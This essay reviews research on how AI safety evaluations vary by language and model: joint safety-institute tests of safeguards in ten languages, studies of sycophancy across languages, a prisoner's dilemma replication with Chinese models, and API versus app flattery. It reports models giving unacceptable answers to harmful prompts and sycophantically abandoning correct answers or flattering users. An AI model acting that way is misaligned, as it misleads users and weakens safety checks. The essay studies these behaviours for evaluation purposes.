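Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and these institutes have run some joint tests. The first, in November 2024, used a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, according to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, examined whether results depend on the language of the test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its results.

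The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Native speakers checked the translations, and reviewers at the institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

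Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, as *All Languages Matter* (2023) had reported for four widely used models. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one of the two models and 73.7% for the other, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. On privacy, results in English were worse than in other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

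Similar average failure rates can also hide differences between languages. The models gave unacceptable answers about as often in Cantonese as in English, but not always to the same prompts.

The institutes also had a third model grade the answers, to test whether automated grading works across languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that began with a warning, though people judged the rest harmful. A grader that makes this mistake more often in one language will make models look safer in that language than they are. Errors of this size could hide or reverse a gap of 10–15% between two languages. The automated grades therefore lack measurement invariance, as some psychological tests do.

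The human judgments are better but not perfectly comparable either, because most languages had only a few reviewers, different people judged different languages, and most results come from a single run. Customs also affected how the models refused. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers would find impolite, so a grader that looked for a plain "no" would miss some refusals.

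### Flattery in different languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them, whether or not they are right. Researchers demonstrated it mainly in English, but several teams have recently tested for it in other languages.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) told three commercial models that a friend held a particular opinion and asked whether the model agreed. They did this with 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked factual multiple-choice questions and then pressed the model to reconsider, for example by saying that most people disagreed. Each team used six languages.

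| Model | What the researchers counted | English | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Agreed with the friend | 18% | Portuguese, 10% | Arabic, 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Agreed with the friend | 11% | Portuguese, 2% | French, 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Agreed with the friend | 3% | English, 3% | Arabic, 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gave up a correct answer* | 51% | Spanish, 46% | Russian, 53% |
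| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gave up a correct answer* | 64% | Japanese, 10% | English, 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Gave up a correct answer* | 26% | Russian, 16% | English, 26% |

*\*On questions that commonly attract misconceptions.*

English had the lowest rate for Claude and the highest for Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini, so a result in English doesn't show whether a model is more or less sycophantic in other languages, or by how much. The clearest example is Qwen, which usually gave up correct answers under pressure in English but rarely did in Japanese. With 100 questions per language, chance could explain some of the smaller gaps in the table, but not the one between Qwen's English and Japanese results.

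The results for the commercial models are less secure, because agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily sycophancy. A model might have given the same view if the prompt hadn't mentioned the friend. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the model also agrees when the friend holds the opposite opinion. GPT-4o both translated the prompts and classified the answers, and people checked its classifications only in English and Arabic, for 50 answers in each language.

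Pokharel and Agrawal note that a model may change its answer because it gave way after answering correctly or because it didn't know the answer. On the misconception questions, Llama changed its answer in about 65% of trials, but in 41% of trials it did so after starting with a wrong answer. They count this as a failure too, which seems harsh, because a user who said the wrong answer was incorrect was right, and the model had good reason to reconsider.

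The kind of pressure also affected which model looked worst. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, Llama gave up 56% of its correct answers on these questions, GPT-5.4 mini 39% and Qwen 31%. When the user said that most people disagreed, Qwen gave up 47%, Llama 41% and GPT-5.4 mini 17%. Two researchers who each used a different one of these challenges would have ranked the models differently.

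### Sycophancy or lack of understanding

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, covered far more languages, 38 in all, with six open-weight models. They did not ask the models to write anything. For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated how probable the model found each reply:

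score = average of log(probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the agreeing reply scored −1.2 and the other scored −1.5, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt. Averaging over tokens keeps a longer reply from scoring lower just because of its length.

Across the six models, the average sycophancy rate was 27% in 19 languages with plenty of training text and 48% in five languages with almost none. Shah and colleagues call the effect of scarce training text universal. All six models did show a higher rate in the five languages, but the pattern was weaker in the 14 languages with limited text. In those, Gemma 3 was only 0.8 percentage points more sycophantic than in the 19 languages with plenty of text, and Sarvam-M, which is designed to handle Indian languages, was 1.0 point less sycophantic.

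The 48% also has a simpler explanation. A model that understood neither reply would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, as long as the two were otherwise equally probable. The increase may therefore show that the models could no longer tell the replies apart, not that they had become more sycophantic. This can't explain every result, since some rates were well above half, but it makes the average weak evidence of sycophancy. Speakers of those languages would get unreliable answers either way.

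The six models were also fairly small. The researchers translated the same opinions into every language, which they acknowledge misses forms of flattery that depend on local politics or customs.

### American and Chinese models

Researchers also need to test whether a finding holds in other families of models. Zúñiga Bolívar did this for a finding from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other nothing. Earlier researchers had asked models from American companies to write strategies for the game, and found that aggressive strategies rarely took over a simulated population.

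Zúñiga Bolívar used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary English. GPT-5.4 Mini translated them all into code, so that differences in programming skill between the Chinese models would not affect the results. In the simulations, more successful players were more likely to be copied, until only one type remained. Some simulations began with mostly aggressive players, but the results below come from those that began with four of each type and had no random errors in play.

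If all three types did equally well, aggressive players would win a third of the simulations. With the basic prompt, they won between 1% (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro), and no style of prompt raised the figure above 23%. The original finding therefore held in Chinese models. The average for the basic prompt was 5.0%, the same as for the Western models.

Cooperative players were the most frequent winners in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 9 of 12 in the Western research. Zúñiga Bolívar advises against reading much into the difference, because several results were close and the Chinese figure rose to 9 of 12 when another model wrote the code.

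He concludes that the laboratory, not the country, determines how cooperative a model's strategies are. The evidence for this is weaker because he tested only one model from each laboratory. He ran each simulation 500 times with the same 25 strategies of each type, which reduces chance variation in the simulations but doesn't show how much the results would change if a model wrote 25 new strategies. Because the models wrote aggressive strategies on request, the experiment measures how well those strategies perform, not how a model would behave without such a request.

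All the prompts were in English, so the experiment tested new model families but no new language. Other behaviour may vary with where a model was developed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites research in which Chinese models emphasised harmony more than Western ones did.

Broader tests are much cheaper with models than with people. Zúñiga Bolívar generated all 1,800 strategies for $39.90, less than the cost of recruiting a few dozen participants in a remote village. Researchers can also test most of the leading models, a level of coverage psychologists cannot reach with humanity. But developers replace their models within months, so even a complete survey of current models would soon be out of date.

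### Products and the people who use them

Researchers usually send prompts to a model through its API, a connection for software, while most people use an app. The app may add instructions, so the same model can behave differently in each. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which a language model played the user in 14 scenarios. GPT-4o's flattery averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, on a scale that went up to 3. GPT-5's averages were almost identical, at 0.77 and 0.78. The team did not report a statistical test of the difference, and simulated users may not behave as real ones do.

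Some questions about AI, such as whether people notice flattery or trust a model that admits doubt, require human participants. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined where participants came from in papers presented between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. For each country, it divided the share of papers with participants from that country by the country's share of the world's population. A country with 4% of the world's people and participants in 40% of the papers would score 10. Because the measure counts papers rather than participants, a study with ten Kenyans gives Kenya as much weight as a study with a thousand.

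### Where the researchers work

A narrow group of researchers may also neglect important questions. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* that AI is narrow in its data, who builds it and who benefits from it. They want people from many more countries to design AI systems, and their own team drew on experience of twelve. In one of their illustrations, a developer wants to bring an AI tutor to Indian villages where people value shared success. Earlier evaluations of the tutor are misleading there because they measured individual achievement, and someone who knew the villages might have chosen a better measure.

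This is plausible, and it resembles psychologists' argument that people tend to study what puzzles them, but the tutor is an illustration, not a documented case. Nobody seems to have counted alignment researchers by country as Arnett counted psychologists, so it is hard to say how concentrated they are. The affiliations of people who test models beyond English or beyond Western companies offer only a hint, because they come from a handful of papers. Shah works in India, Aldahlawi in Saudi Arabia and Zúñiga Bolívar in Colombia, which fits the idea that researchers elsewhere ask different questions. But Pokharel and Agrawal work in Oregon, and Yong was at Brown University in Rhode Island.

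Much technical work does not depend on which people researchers sample. Pokharel and Agrawal cite research that traced sycophancy to a small fraction of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Teams in Nairobi and San Francisco that ran the same analysis on the same model should get the same result. The choice of prompts still matters. Research on sycophancy has been almost entirely in English, and the components that explain why Qwen gives in to users in English may not explain why it rarely does so in Japanese. Researchers anywhere could wrongly assume that they do, and could correct the mistake by running the analysis in both languages.

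The Cantonese part of the joint tests comes closest to showing that location can change a result. The Canadian institute, which was responsible for this part, had the prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese with Hong Kong's customs in mind. But reviewers judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use became invalid. The same answer could therefore count as a failure in one place but not the other.

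The Canadian team itself reported this mismatch in the test's design. It does not show that researchers in Canada judge models differently because of their background. To test that, the institutes could ask reviewers in Hong Kong and Canada to judge the same Cantonese answers under the same written rules, including which country's law applies. If reviewers still disagreed more between the groups than within them, their backgrounds would be a likely cause.
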